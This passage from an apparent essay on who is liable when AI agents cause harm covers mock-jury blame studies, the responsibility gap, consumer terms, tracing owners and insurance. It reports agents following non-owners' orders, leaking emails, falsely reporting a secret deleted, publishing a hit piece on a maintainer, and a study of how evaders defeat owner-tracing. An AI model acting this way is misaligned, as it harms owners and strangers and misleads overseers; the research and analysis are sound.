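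Gabison and Xian argue that contracts are a good way to allocate these risks once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. This is reasonable when both parties can negotiate, as a bank and a large system provider can. Interface notes that companies further down the supply chain often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power, and a consumer usually cannot negotiate at all. If a small owner agrees to indemnify the developer, the cost can also shift away from the only company that could have retrained the model.

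### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign percentages when an AI system is involved. They published their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged two of four cases, giving 398 sets of answers. The cases were the deleted records, a leaked manuscript, a weight-loss plan that ended in kidney damage, and a scammer's use of a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Each involved a $100,000 loss, a victim, a user, and a company that had both developed and supplied the AI. Of these parties, the user corresponds most closely to an owner.

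After some training on legal fault, participants divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. Participants blamed the AI more often in the deleted-records case (37% of answers), where it had helped cause the harm, than in the weight-loss case (10%), where it had not. Seeing everyday AI systems as more human-like was at most weakly linked to blaming the AI.

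The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had each originally assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share.

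"Blame leakage" is the study's term for the AI's share of blame going to the victim or user. Under a rule that the company should absorb the AI's entire share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), and the user gained blame in 48 of them. But the 73% includes people who scaled up everyone's share, which is not unreasonable. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and the user gained blame in 16.

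The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI hurts owners and victims, but it isn't an average shift, and some participants moved more than a proportional share of the blame to the company instead. The study also had no comparison group that divided the blame twice under the same instructions, so some of the movement could come from people reconsidering their answers.

The last stage of the study covered "liability cliffs", where a small change in fault causes a large jump in what someone pays. Suppose joint and several liability starts at 51% fault, the shop is 10% at fault, and the restaurant has no money. The shop gets $50,000 if the developer is 50% at fault, but $90,000 if the developer is 51% at fault. A juror who wanted to help the shop might assign the developer the extra 1%.

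Participants learned either two rules without cliffs or one rule with a cliff and one without, and a live calculator showed them the dollar result of each division of responsibility. The four cliffs came from joint and several liability, its 51% version, contributory negligence, and a rule under which a victim who is at least 50% at fault receives nothing.

Few people moved their answers across a cliff. Those who learned about one did so in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) for those who did not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they made a result favourable to the victim about 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One person raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, and another cut the victim's from 50% to 49%. Nobody who crossed a cliff gave the rule or the money as a reason.

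The study may underestimate how often jurors would do this. For contributory negligence, only 23% of answers were close enough to the cutoff, and on the relevant side of it, to test this well. Participants also didn't know whether either defendant could pay, which removed one reason to assign more responsibility to a rich one. All participants were meant to have at least a bachelor's degree, and they judged short written cases alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. The results are useful evidence about first reactions, but a real jury might divide responsibility differently after discussing the case.

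Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. If blame shifted from a rich company to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from the company, as long as the company was partly at fault. The proposal would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim. Under the same rule, a hospital that was slightly careless with an agent from a small, bankrupt supplier could have to pay nearly the whole loss, even though the supplier had far more control over how the agent worked.

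## Is it fair to hold owners responsible?

A hospital that had to pay a bankrupt supplier's share of a loss could reasonably call that unfair. A more basic objection is that nobody should be held responsible for the actions of a machine they could neither control nor understand.

### Responsibility without control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made this objection long before anyone could buy an AI agent. It has two premises:

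1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among suitable alternatives.
2. Nobody has that much control over a machine that changes its own rules as it operates.

If both are true, some harm has nobody who can justly answer for it. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

The gap does not arise with ordinary machines, because an operator who has read the manual knows what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

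Matthias thought that learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In one example, a lift system in an office tower adapts to traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. An expert could not check every decision either, because a machine that needs constant expert supervision is of little use.

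The second premise is roughly true of agents. Matthias was mainly writing about machines that keep learning while they work, whereas the model behind an agent has usually finished training. But agents can keep notes, and some can rewrite their own instructions, so their owners still cannot predict every step.

The first premise is more doubtful. It is plausible for blame and punishment, but Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and the law often separates them. An employer who chose and supervised a clerk well may still have to pay for the clerk's carelessness, even though few people would say the employer did anything wrong.

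Negligence law is largely consistent with the first premise, because reasonable precautions are normally within the owner's control. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument against strict liability than against a duty to take reasonable steps.

### How far can owners govern their agents?

A duty to take precautions is fair only if the precautions work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that Andrew used to book his gym class, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent had an email account, long-term memory and its own isolated machine on which it could run commands, and each had an owner with administrative control.

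The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails. When a non-owner asked the same agent to delete a secret, it disabled its owner's email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message containing it was still in the mailbox.

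The agents also passed several tests by refusing to forge the sender of an email, spread malicious instructions to other agents, or alter stored messages.

The study cannot show how often an ordinary owner would have these problems, because the researchers looked for examples of failure and did not estimate failure rates. They describe the system as an early prototype, and they gave the agents unrestricted power to run commands, which a cautious owner would avoid. Later models may behave differently.

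Still, the results are useful because they separate two kinds of control. The owners had little control over an agent's judgement. The agent's instructions named an owner, but the model could not reliably verify who was giving an order. Shapira and colleagues think better engineering may not fully solve this, because a model receives instructions and ordinary data in the same form.

Owners had much more control over what an agent could access than over whether it followed instructions. They could, for example, let an agent read a calendar but not change it. An agent without access to an email account could not have given away the account's contents. It is therefore fair to expect owners to restrict access, and less fair to blame them when an agent disregards a sensible instruction.

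Shapira and colleagues list four parties who might be at fault for the disabled email: the person who made the request, the owner who had not set access controls, the makers of OpenClaw and the model's developer. They do not decide between them. At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to explain what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures it would miss.

### Choice, benefit and the victim

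Another reply to Matthias is that an owner who cannot control each step still chose to delegate the task, accepted some autonomy, and hoped to benefit from it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view and gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the service in the first place.

An object cannot be sued. When one causes harm, courts either trace responsibility to a person or treat the event as an "act of god", as Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*. Harm caused by an AI agent that someone set to work looks more like the first case than like a lightning strike.

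An owner's choice to use an agent is a good reason to hold it responsible when the owner is a bank that replaced a fixed script with an agent. This reason is weaker for an employee whose manager requires the agent, or a consumer whose browser came with one switched on. Owners also benefit from agents, which is a reason for them to pay for some of the harm. It does not show that they should pay for all of it, because developers and system providers earn money from agents too. IMDA's group suggested asking whether each party's share of the risk reflects its share of the benefit.

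The most persuasive part of this reply is that the victim bears the loss if neither the owner nor anyone else pays. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the party who grants permission is often not the party who needs a remedy. It found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. If it is unfair to make someone bear a loss they had no control over, making the victim bear it is even more unfair than making the owner bear it.

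Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault. Doing the same for harm from agents could be fairer to both owners and victims, but a tax-funded scheme would make people who never use agents subsidise those who do. It could also become expensive. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that agents could create a "flood of activity" with no responsible entity behind it.

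Careful owners, like careless ones, chose to use an agent and benefit from it, and the people their agents harm are just as innocent. Anyone who finds these arguments decisive should therefore support strict liability, which makes owners liable even if they took reasonable steps to prevent harm and which also has economic arguments in its favor. Someone who would hold owners liable only when they failed to take those steps has to give some weight to Matthias's point that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control.

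### Replacing people with software

Schneier objects to excusing businesses from liability for AI's mistakes. He argues that if AI were cheaper and also spared them that liability, they would have little reason to hire writers, lawyers or doctors.

A hypothetical clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and carelessly causes $5,000 of harm to outsiders, which the firm has to pay for. An agent would cost $40,000 and cause $20,000 of harm.

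| | Clerk | Agent, if the firm is excused | Agent, if the firm pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running cost | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Harm the firm pays for | $5,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Harm outsiders bear | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Cost to the firm | $55,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost to everyone together | $55,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If the law excuses the firm from paying for harm the agent causes, the firm saves $15,000 by replacing its clerk with the agent, even though the switch leaves society as a whole $5,000 worse off. The firm keeps the clerk if it has to pay for that harm.

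This is a strong argument against excusing owners completely. It is weaker against a negligence rule, because the firm would still pay for harm it should have prevented. It also supports treating agents the same as employees, but not more harshly. It barely applies to Alice, who was not replacing anyone when she asked an agent to book a class.

Schneier also thinks clear liability could help agents become popular. Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that make purchases for people. He asks why anyone would trust such a system if Visa would not take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want.

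### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worried more about people assigning responsibility to the wrong person than about a lack of responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

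One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading from a tank that the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters.

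Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Media coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who was looking down shortly before the crash.

Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, though she thought one could influence the other. Her argument does not excuse every owner. If a hospital's agent harms a patient, the person closest to the harm may be a nurse who approved the agent's action, but the hospital decided how the system worked and how much time the nurse had to check the action. Making the hospital pay would help keep the nurse from becoming the crumple zone.

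Approval steps can make this problem worse. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using coding agents, concludes that giving users final approval is not enough to make their responsibility meaningful. One participant accepted code and ran test cases, understanding what the code should produce but not all of how it worked. A hospital should not be able to meet its own duty by adding an approval step that its staff lack the time or knowledge to use properly.

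Experiments suggest that the nearest human does not always get all the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user lower ratings when the story included a developer, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed. In the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, however, jurors shifted some of the blame from the AI to the user even though the company that deployed the AI was a party to the case. A company's involvement may therefore reduce the blame users receive without removing it.

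### Consumers and their terms of use

Alice was both the owner and the nearest human, so Elish's concern applies to her. The argument from choice is also weaker for consumers. Choosing to use an agent is a good reason to hold someone responsible only if that person could understand the risk and had a realistic alternative. Consumers often cannot understand the risk and have no realistic alternative, and they cannot negotiate the terms.

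One reader of TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, which endorsed Schneier's position, guessed that licence agreements put all the responsibility on the end user. Anthropic's consumer terms come close to this by making users responsible for "all Actions" that its services take on their behalf, including operating software and interacting with other systems. Anthropic also warns, in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, that actions may not "operate as you intended". Together, the clauses make users responsible even for actions they did not intend.

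A contract with Anthropic cannot by itself make a user liable to a stranger. Someone whose data Alice's agent exposed would still have to prove negligence. But if Alice had to pay, the terms could make it harder for her to recover the money from the provider. They could also lead her to believe she had no case. Elish notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

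Singapore and some other countries limit what a business can disclaim. IMDA's group also wanted companies to describe an agent's limits in language users could understand, and to avoid overstating its reliability and then relying on a broad disclaimer.

A separate standard of care would answer part of the objection. A court would compare Alice's conduct with that of a "reasonable non-technical user" and expect more of businesses. Some jurors already think this way. In earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

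The distinction works in most cases. For example, the UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business, craft or profession. But a two-person shop may have no more knowledge of agents or bargaining power than Alice. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home and gives it unrestricted access has made more choices than she did, even though both are consumers. A court should therefore treat the category as a starting point and also consider which settings the owner could understand and change.

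A victim loses just as much when the agent belongs to a consumer as when it belongs to a bank. If a lower standard excuses the consumer, the victim can recover only if someone else pays. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making the agent provider primarily responsible when an agent exceeds its authority or when automation under the provider's control is unsafe. The account holder would be responsible for deliberate misuse, fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings.

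This would protect Alice but is too generous to some other owners. A consumer who carelessly gave an agent access to every account, without seeing a warning, would not clearly fall into any of the account holder's categories. A better list would include ordinary carelessness, judged by what a non-technical user could reasonably have done.

Even a well-designed standard would be of limited use to consumers who could not afford a dispute. IMDA's group therefore suggested simpler and faster dispute resolution, along with record-keeping requirements or legal presumptions to help users and third parties prove what went wrong.

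### Luck

Suppose two clinics each let an agent delete patient records without approval. One agent deletes a duplicate that nobody misses. The other deletes a thousand patients' records, and its clinic owes $500,000. If equally careless people deserve equal treatment, the difference in liability looks unfair. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

Some of the luck may come from the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. The agents had the same owner and ran on the same model, but one refused and the other moved the file. Their memories or instructions may have differed, though their owner could easily have expected the same response from both. An owner whose agent happens to refuse a bad request may never discover that the agent had too much access.

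The best reply is that damages are based on the victim's loss, not on how badly the defendant behaved. If the second clinic paid half because it was no more careless than the first, its injured patients would bear the other half of their losses themselves. The first clinic pays nothing because none of its patients were injured.

The clinics also faced the same risk beforehand. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss, each had an expected cost of $500. With suitable insurance, both could pay similar premiums instead of one paying the whole loss. This reply is less comforting to a consumer without insurance, who could be bankrupted by a single large claim.

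A regulator could treat the clinics more equally by fining both for the missing approval step. But it would be unlikely to investigate the clinic that harmed nobody. Fines would also not compensate the second clinic's patients unless the law directed the money to them.

Other differences are harder to justify. Under a liability cliff, a juror's choice between 50% and 51% fault can change what a defendant owes by tens of thousands of dollars, even though the victim's loss and everyone's conduct are the same. Lawmakers could remove the cliff by making each defendant liable only for its own share. Careless owners would still have to pay, but the victim would bear any share that a defendant could not pay.

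## Can owners be identified, sued and made to pay?

Someone who deserves compensation under any of these rules still has to find the owner, prove the case in a court with power over the owner, and collect the money. A claim can fail at any of these steps, even if the owner was plainly careless.

### An agent with no known owner

A coding agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the widely used charting tool Matplotlib, in a blog post. The agent's owner later came forward, but only anonymously, according to Shambaugh's account in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

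The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as open-source software designed to run on the user's own computer. Using it does not require an account with a system provider. The owner ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts. Isolating an agent is good security practice, but it also made the owner harder to find because the agent's activity did not lead back to the owner's accounts. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

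The owner's statement would be useful evidence of carelessness. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the owner told it only to act more professionally and left it running for six more days. But Shambaugh would need the owner's name and address to collect damages.

### Linking an agent to an account

OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, but the model behind it often does not. If the agent calls a model on a company's servers, that company usually has an account for whoever is paying. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim can see what the agent did but not which account it used, while the model company has the account but does not know what the agent did elsewhere. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its servers and began reconstructing it,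 but could not tell from the traffic that the agents were OpenAI's. That became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match the two sets of records. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference number in a support message. It then asks each model company to search its logs for that text within a narrow period. A match identifies the account. MJ Rathbun regularly checked GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, for mentions of itself, so a reply there could have carried the text. Switching between models would not have prevented a match, as long as the company whose model read the reply took part and still had its logs.

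Tracing by reference code works well against owners who are not trying to hide, which should include most careless ones. In the researchers' tests, a simple search found every code that reached the model. An owner who expects to be traced can use software to rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. To trace these owners, the researchers hid a combination of broader features in the text, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, and trained software to recognise them.

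That version is much less certain. With five hidden features, it found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of unmarked ones, so it would flag about 150 of 10,000 unrelated conversations held during the search period. A stricter setting with nine features would flag about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. When the researchers simulated an evader who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared, detection in the five-feature test fell to 19.2%. A match is a reason to investigate an account, but would be poor evidence on its own that the account holder owned the agent.

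The method also cannot trace a model that runs entirely on the owner's computer, because no outside company has a log. Elsewhere in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh makes the same point about the limits of self-regulation by the big AI companies and calls for rules on AI identification and "ownership traceability".

### Identifiers and registration

A more direct approach is to make agents carry identification. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists several schemes, including digital identities that other parties can verify, identifiers for each running copy of a system, and permissions that leave an auditable record. According to the update, these schemes are too new to judge and would have to withstand tampering and circumvention.

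Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare identifying the owners of AI agents to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. They doubt that voluntary schemes would be enough, because the risk of liability gives anyone who runs an agent a reason to keep it untraceable. They want the law to require "A-corps", companies that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. Each action on an A-corp's behalf would need a digital certificate that a victim could use to trace the company and then its owners. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes nearly the opposite, a system in which agents issue their own identities, hold their own money and need no human sponsor. Under Xu's scheme, a misbehaving agent would lose reputation, but that would not compensate a stranger it had harmed.

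Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, is the most developed American proposal for registering agents. It would give people the right to use an agent on very large online platforms, and companies that offer such agents would register with the FTC. The June draft (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) also covers people who run an agent for themselves, so someone like MJ Rathbun's owner might have to register. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered. NIST would identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration.

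The register would give victims only limited help. It would list whoever operates or offers the agent, which for most consumers is the system provider. A victim of Alice's booking agent could find the company that supplied it, but would need that company's customer records to find Alice. The draft bill also applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, which excludes a gym's booking system and perhaps GitHub. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address agents that control a person's browser and use a site as if they were that person.

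The draft requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but the user can obtain these on request and have them deleted. It also requires the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", but the FTC would enforce that duty, and the draft does not create a claim for injured strangers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced does not allocate losses when a properly identified agent acts without authorisation. If an agent misunderstood a request for a good hotel and booked a very expensive one, the parties might know whose agent it was but still disagree about who should pay.

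Identifying owners could reduce their privacy, because it could connect a person to every harmless thing an agent reads, buys or posts for them. Agents could instead carry a number like a car's number plate, which anyone can note but only the authorities and people with a good reason can trace to a name. A court could order the registry to reveal the owner's name after a victim had shown evidence of harm. Limiting access to the name matters because publishing it could start a witch hunt. Shambaugh found clues about where the owner in his case lived but did not publish them for this reason.

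A number plate also works because police can stop a car without one, whereas an unregistered agent that logs in with an ordinary account and behaves like a person is hard to stop. Registration would therefore make careless owners easier to find, but owners determined to evade it would have to be traced in other ways. Registration would still be worthwhile if most harm comes from careless owners, but a requirement that burdened every hobbyist would be hard to justify.

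### Getting the records

A victim who does not know the owner's name can ask a court to make someone else reveal it. English courts can order an innocent party mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, under a rule from *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973). The victim usually pays that party's costs. In America, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that may know who he is. If the claim is about something Doe published, courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before they allow him to be identified, to protect anonymous speech.

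One court order may not be enough to identify an owner. GitHub might have only an email address, the email company might have only an internet address, and that address might belong to a service that hides its customers' identities. Each step takes time, and companies may delete their logs in the meantime.

After finding the owner, the victim needs evidence of what the owner did.

| Who has it | Likely records | Main difficulty for a victim |
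| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Instructions, permissions, approvals, the agent's stored notes | The owner can delete or alter them |
| Model company | Text sent to and from the model, linked to an account | It may keep them only briefly |
| System provider | Settings, tool calls, warnings shown to the owner | Self-hosted software may send it nothing |
| Website or platform | Logins, posts, purchases, deletions | They rarely show why the agent acted |

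Shambaugh had to judge the owner's role from the agent's public activity and what the owner chose to say. He thought there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without the owner's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. One of his clues was that the agent's code submission, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. There is a person to sue in all three scenarios, but the claim would differ. If the owner ordered the attack, the claim would be about a deliberate act, but if the agent acted alone, Shambaugh would have to show that the owner supervised it carelessly.

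Examining an agent's records can cost more than the claim is worth. Suppose an agent causes a shop $15,000 of loss, and an expert would charge $25,000 to determine from the logs whether an approval step would have prevented it. Suing alone would make little financial sense for the shop, particularly in America, where the winner normally still pays its own lawyers. If the agent harmed 1,000 shops in the same way, one investigation could serve them all at $25 each. Collective lawsuits can therefore partly solve the problem when one agent harms many people, but they do not help when each victim was harmed by a different agent.

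Courts can make a claim cheaper to prove by requiring the owner to supply more of the evidence. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to businesses that run agents. A hospital that could not produce its approval logs would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable steps.

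The system provider controls most of the records of Alice's agent, so a court could instead order the provider to produce them. The court could draw a conclusion against Alice only if she had deleted something after learning of the harm. No presumption helps a victim who has not yet found the owner.

### When owner and victim are in different countries

Suppose a Singapore firm uses an American company's model to run an agent, which breaks into a German shop's server and deletes the shop's sales records. The shop needs a court that can hear the claim and a judgment it can enforce where the firm has assets.

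A German court could probably hear the claim because the damage happened in Germany, and under EU rules it would usually apply German law for the same reason. But if the firm had no assets in Germany and ignored the case, the shop would have to ask a Singapore court to enforce the judgment. Singapore courts generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to its court's jurisdiction. Damage done in Germany by the firm's AI agent would not normally be enough.

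The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes court judgments easier to enforce between the countries that have joined it, which include the EU's members and the United Kingdom. Its rule for harm outside a contract covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that caused the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. Most of the harm that software agents have done so far would fall outside that rule, because deleted records are not tangible property and the convention excludes defamation altogether.

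An American court can usually hear a claim against someone from outside its state only if that person deliberately did something connected with the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that injuring someone who lives there is not enough. If an owner in Singapore told an agent to find cheap storage and the agent broke into a server in Texas, the owner could argue that he had never aimed anything at Texas. A court might reply that he chose to send an agent onto the open internet, but that is true of every owner, so the same reasoning would let American courts hear almost any such case, whichever state they sit in.

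Suing in the owner's home country avoids the enforcement problem, but the shop would need foreign lawyers and might face a different standard of care. A federal statute lets American courts order people and companies in their district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, though a court can refuse. This could help the shop because many agents run on models from American companies, which may have relevant records.

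Arbel and colleagues suggest using chokepoints, such as access to American markets and computing power, to make foreign operators comply with rules. For example, a model company could require business customers to name someone in each major market who can accept lawsuits on their behalf. This would make it easier to sue an ordinary business in Singapore, but it would not help against someone who runs a downloaded model under a false name.

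### Owners who cannot pay

A victim who wins in the right court may find that the owner has very little money. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell showed in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that such people also have less reason to take care, because they cannot lose more than they own, however much harm they cause.

Suppose an owner has $20,000 and runs an agent that could cause $1 million of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% a year, and an approval step costing $3,000 a year would reduce it to 0.5%.

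| | Without approval | With approval | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to others | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Owner's expected payment under strict liability | $400 | $100 | $300 |
| Owner's expected payment under negligence | $400 | $0 | $400 |

The approval step costs $3,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worth having. But an owner who considers only the money would skip it under either rule, because it saves the owner at most $400.

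Negligence gives owners slightly more reason to take the precaution, because a careful owner owes no damages. Let A be the owner's assets, B the cost of the precaution, and P₀ and P₁ the probability of harm without and with it. As long as the harm exceeds A, the owner takes the precaution under strict liability if B < (P₀ − P₁) × A, and under negligence if B < P₀ × A. In this example, the owner would take it only with assets above $200,000 under strict liability, or above $150,000 under negligence. The usual comparison between the two rules leaves out this advantage of negligence, although an owner with $20,000 is far below both thresholds.

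Agents could make it more common for owners to be liable for more damage than they can pay for. A person with $20,000 could rarely do $1 million of damage by hand, except with a car, but an agent with internet access can act on thousands of accounts. A company can also deliberately limit what victims can collect by putting its agents into a subsidiary with few assets. A-corps raise the same problem, because their owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could make the owners pay personally if an A-corp had too little capital. It would be safer to require enough money or insurance before the agent starts work.

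A victim can sometimes collect from someone other than the owner, such as a jointly liable developer. But if only the owner was careless, there may be nobody else to pay.

### Compulsory insurance

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses, like the insurance most drivers must have. The insurer would pay victims when the owner could not. Insurance could also restore the owner's reason to take care. Under strict liability, and ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover in the example would cost $20,000 a year without the approval step and $5,000 with it. Spending $3,000 on approvals would then cut the owner's premium by $15,000.

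The owner would be unlikely to buy this policy voluntarily because, even with the approval step, it would cost $5,000 and protect the owner from an expected payment of $100. That is the main reason to make insurance compulsory. The premium would also make some owners stop running the agent, as strict liability would if owners could pay for the harm themselves.

Insurance premiums can reward care only if the insurer knows whether the owner uses the approval step. An insurer that does not know can still give owners some reason to be careful by making them pay the first part of any loss, but an owner with $20,000 cannot pay much of a $1 million claim.

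The policy is hard to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from, and a new model can behave differently from the one they studied. Weil and colleagues warn that losses may also arrive together because many agents depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely have more than 20. If they all come from one shared flaw, it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but in the second case the insurer needs access to $1 billion.

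Weil and colleagues suggest punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for disasters too large to insure. A court could add them after a smaller accident that might easily have been a catastrophe. The threat of punitive damages could influence a rich developer, but it would not affect an owner who could not pay even ordinary damages.

Compulsory insurance also needs enforcement, and it is much easier to check whether a car is insured than whether a program on someone's laptop is. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could charge a small fee on the use of commercial models and pay people whose claims fail because nobody can find the owner. It would have to check claims carefully, since people could easily commit fraud by blaming an unknown agent. Users of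 commercial models would also be paying for harm done by people who had avoided those models.

### What insurers now cover

American insurers have been moving away from covering AI by default. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the policy most businesses rely on when a stranger sues them. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, but it would still exclude a claim like Shambaugh's against a business whose agent had defamed someone.

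Insurers and businesses are likely to argue over the words "arising out of" in AI exclusions, as the title of Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*, suggests. If an agent schedules a delivery and the driver hits a cyclist, the insurer could say that the accident arose out of AI because the agent sent the driver there, and the business would reply that the driver caused it. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

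*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most businesses have not checked theirs. Erin Kenneally makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in persuading people that the gap in cover is large. But the exclusions are real, and a business can lose cover at renewal without having changed anything about its agents.

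Even without an AI exclusion, an owner may have no policy that covers an agent's mistake. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion as an example. Standard general liability wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. Cyber insurance usually covers security failures, and an insurer might argue that there was none because the agent used a working key. Professional liability insurance could cover claims from the rental firms that PocketOS served, if the policy had no AI exclusion.

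Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the company Armilla, for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate, but is less suited to an agent that causes harm while performing as well as ever, for example by breaking into a server to finish its task. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

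These products are mostly for businesses. Alice would have to hope that her home insurance covered her, and home policies typically cover mainly injuries and damage to physical property.

### Insurers as safety inspectors

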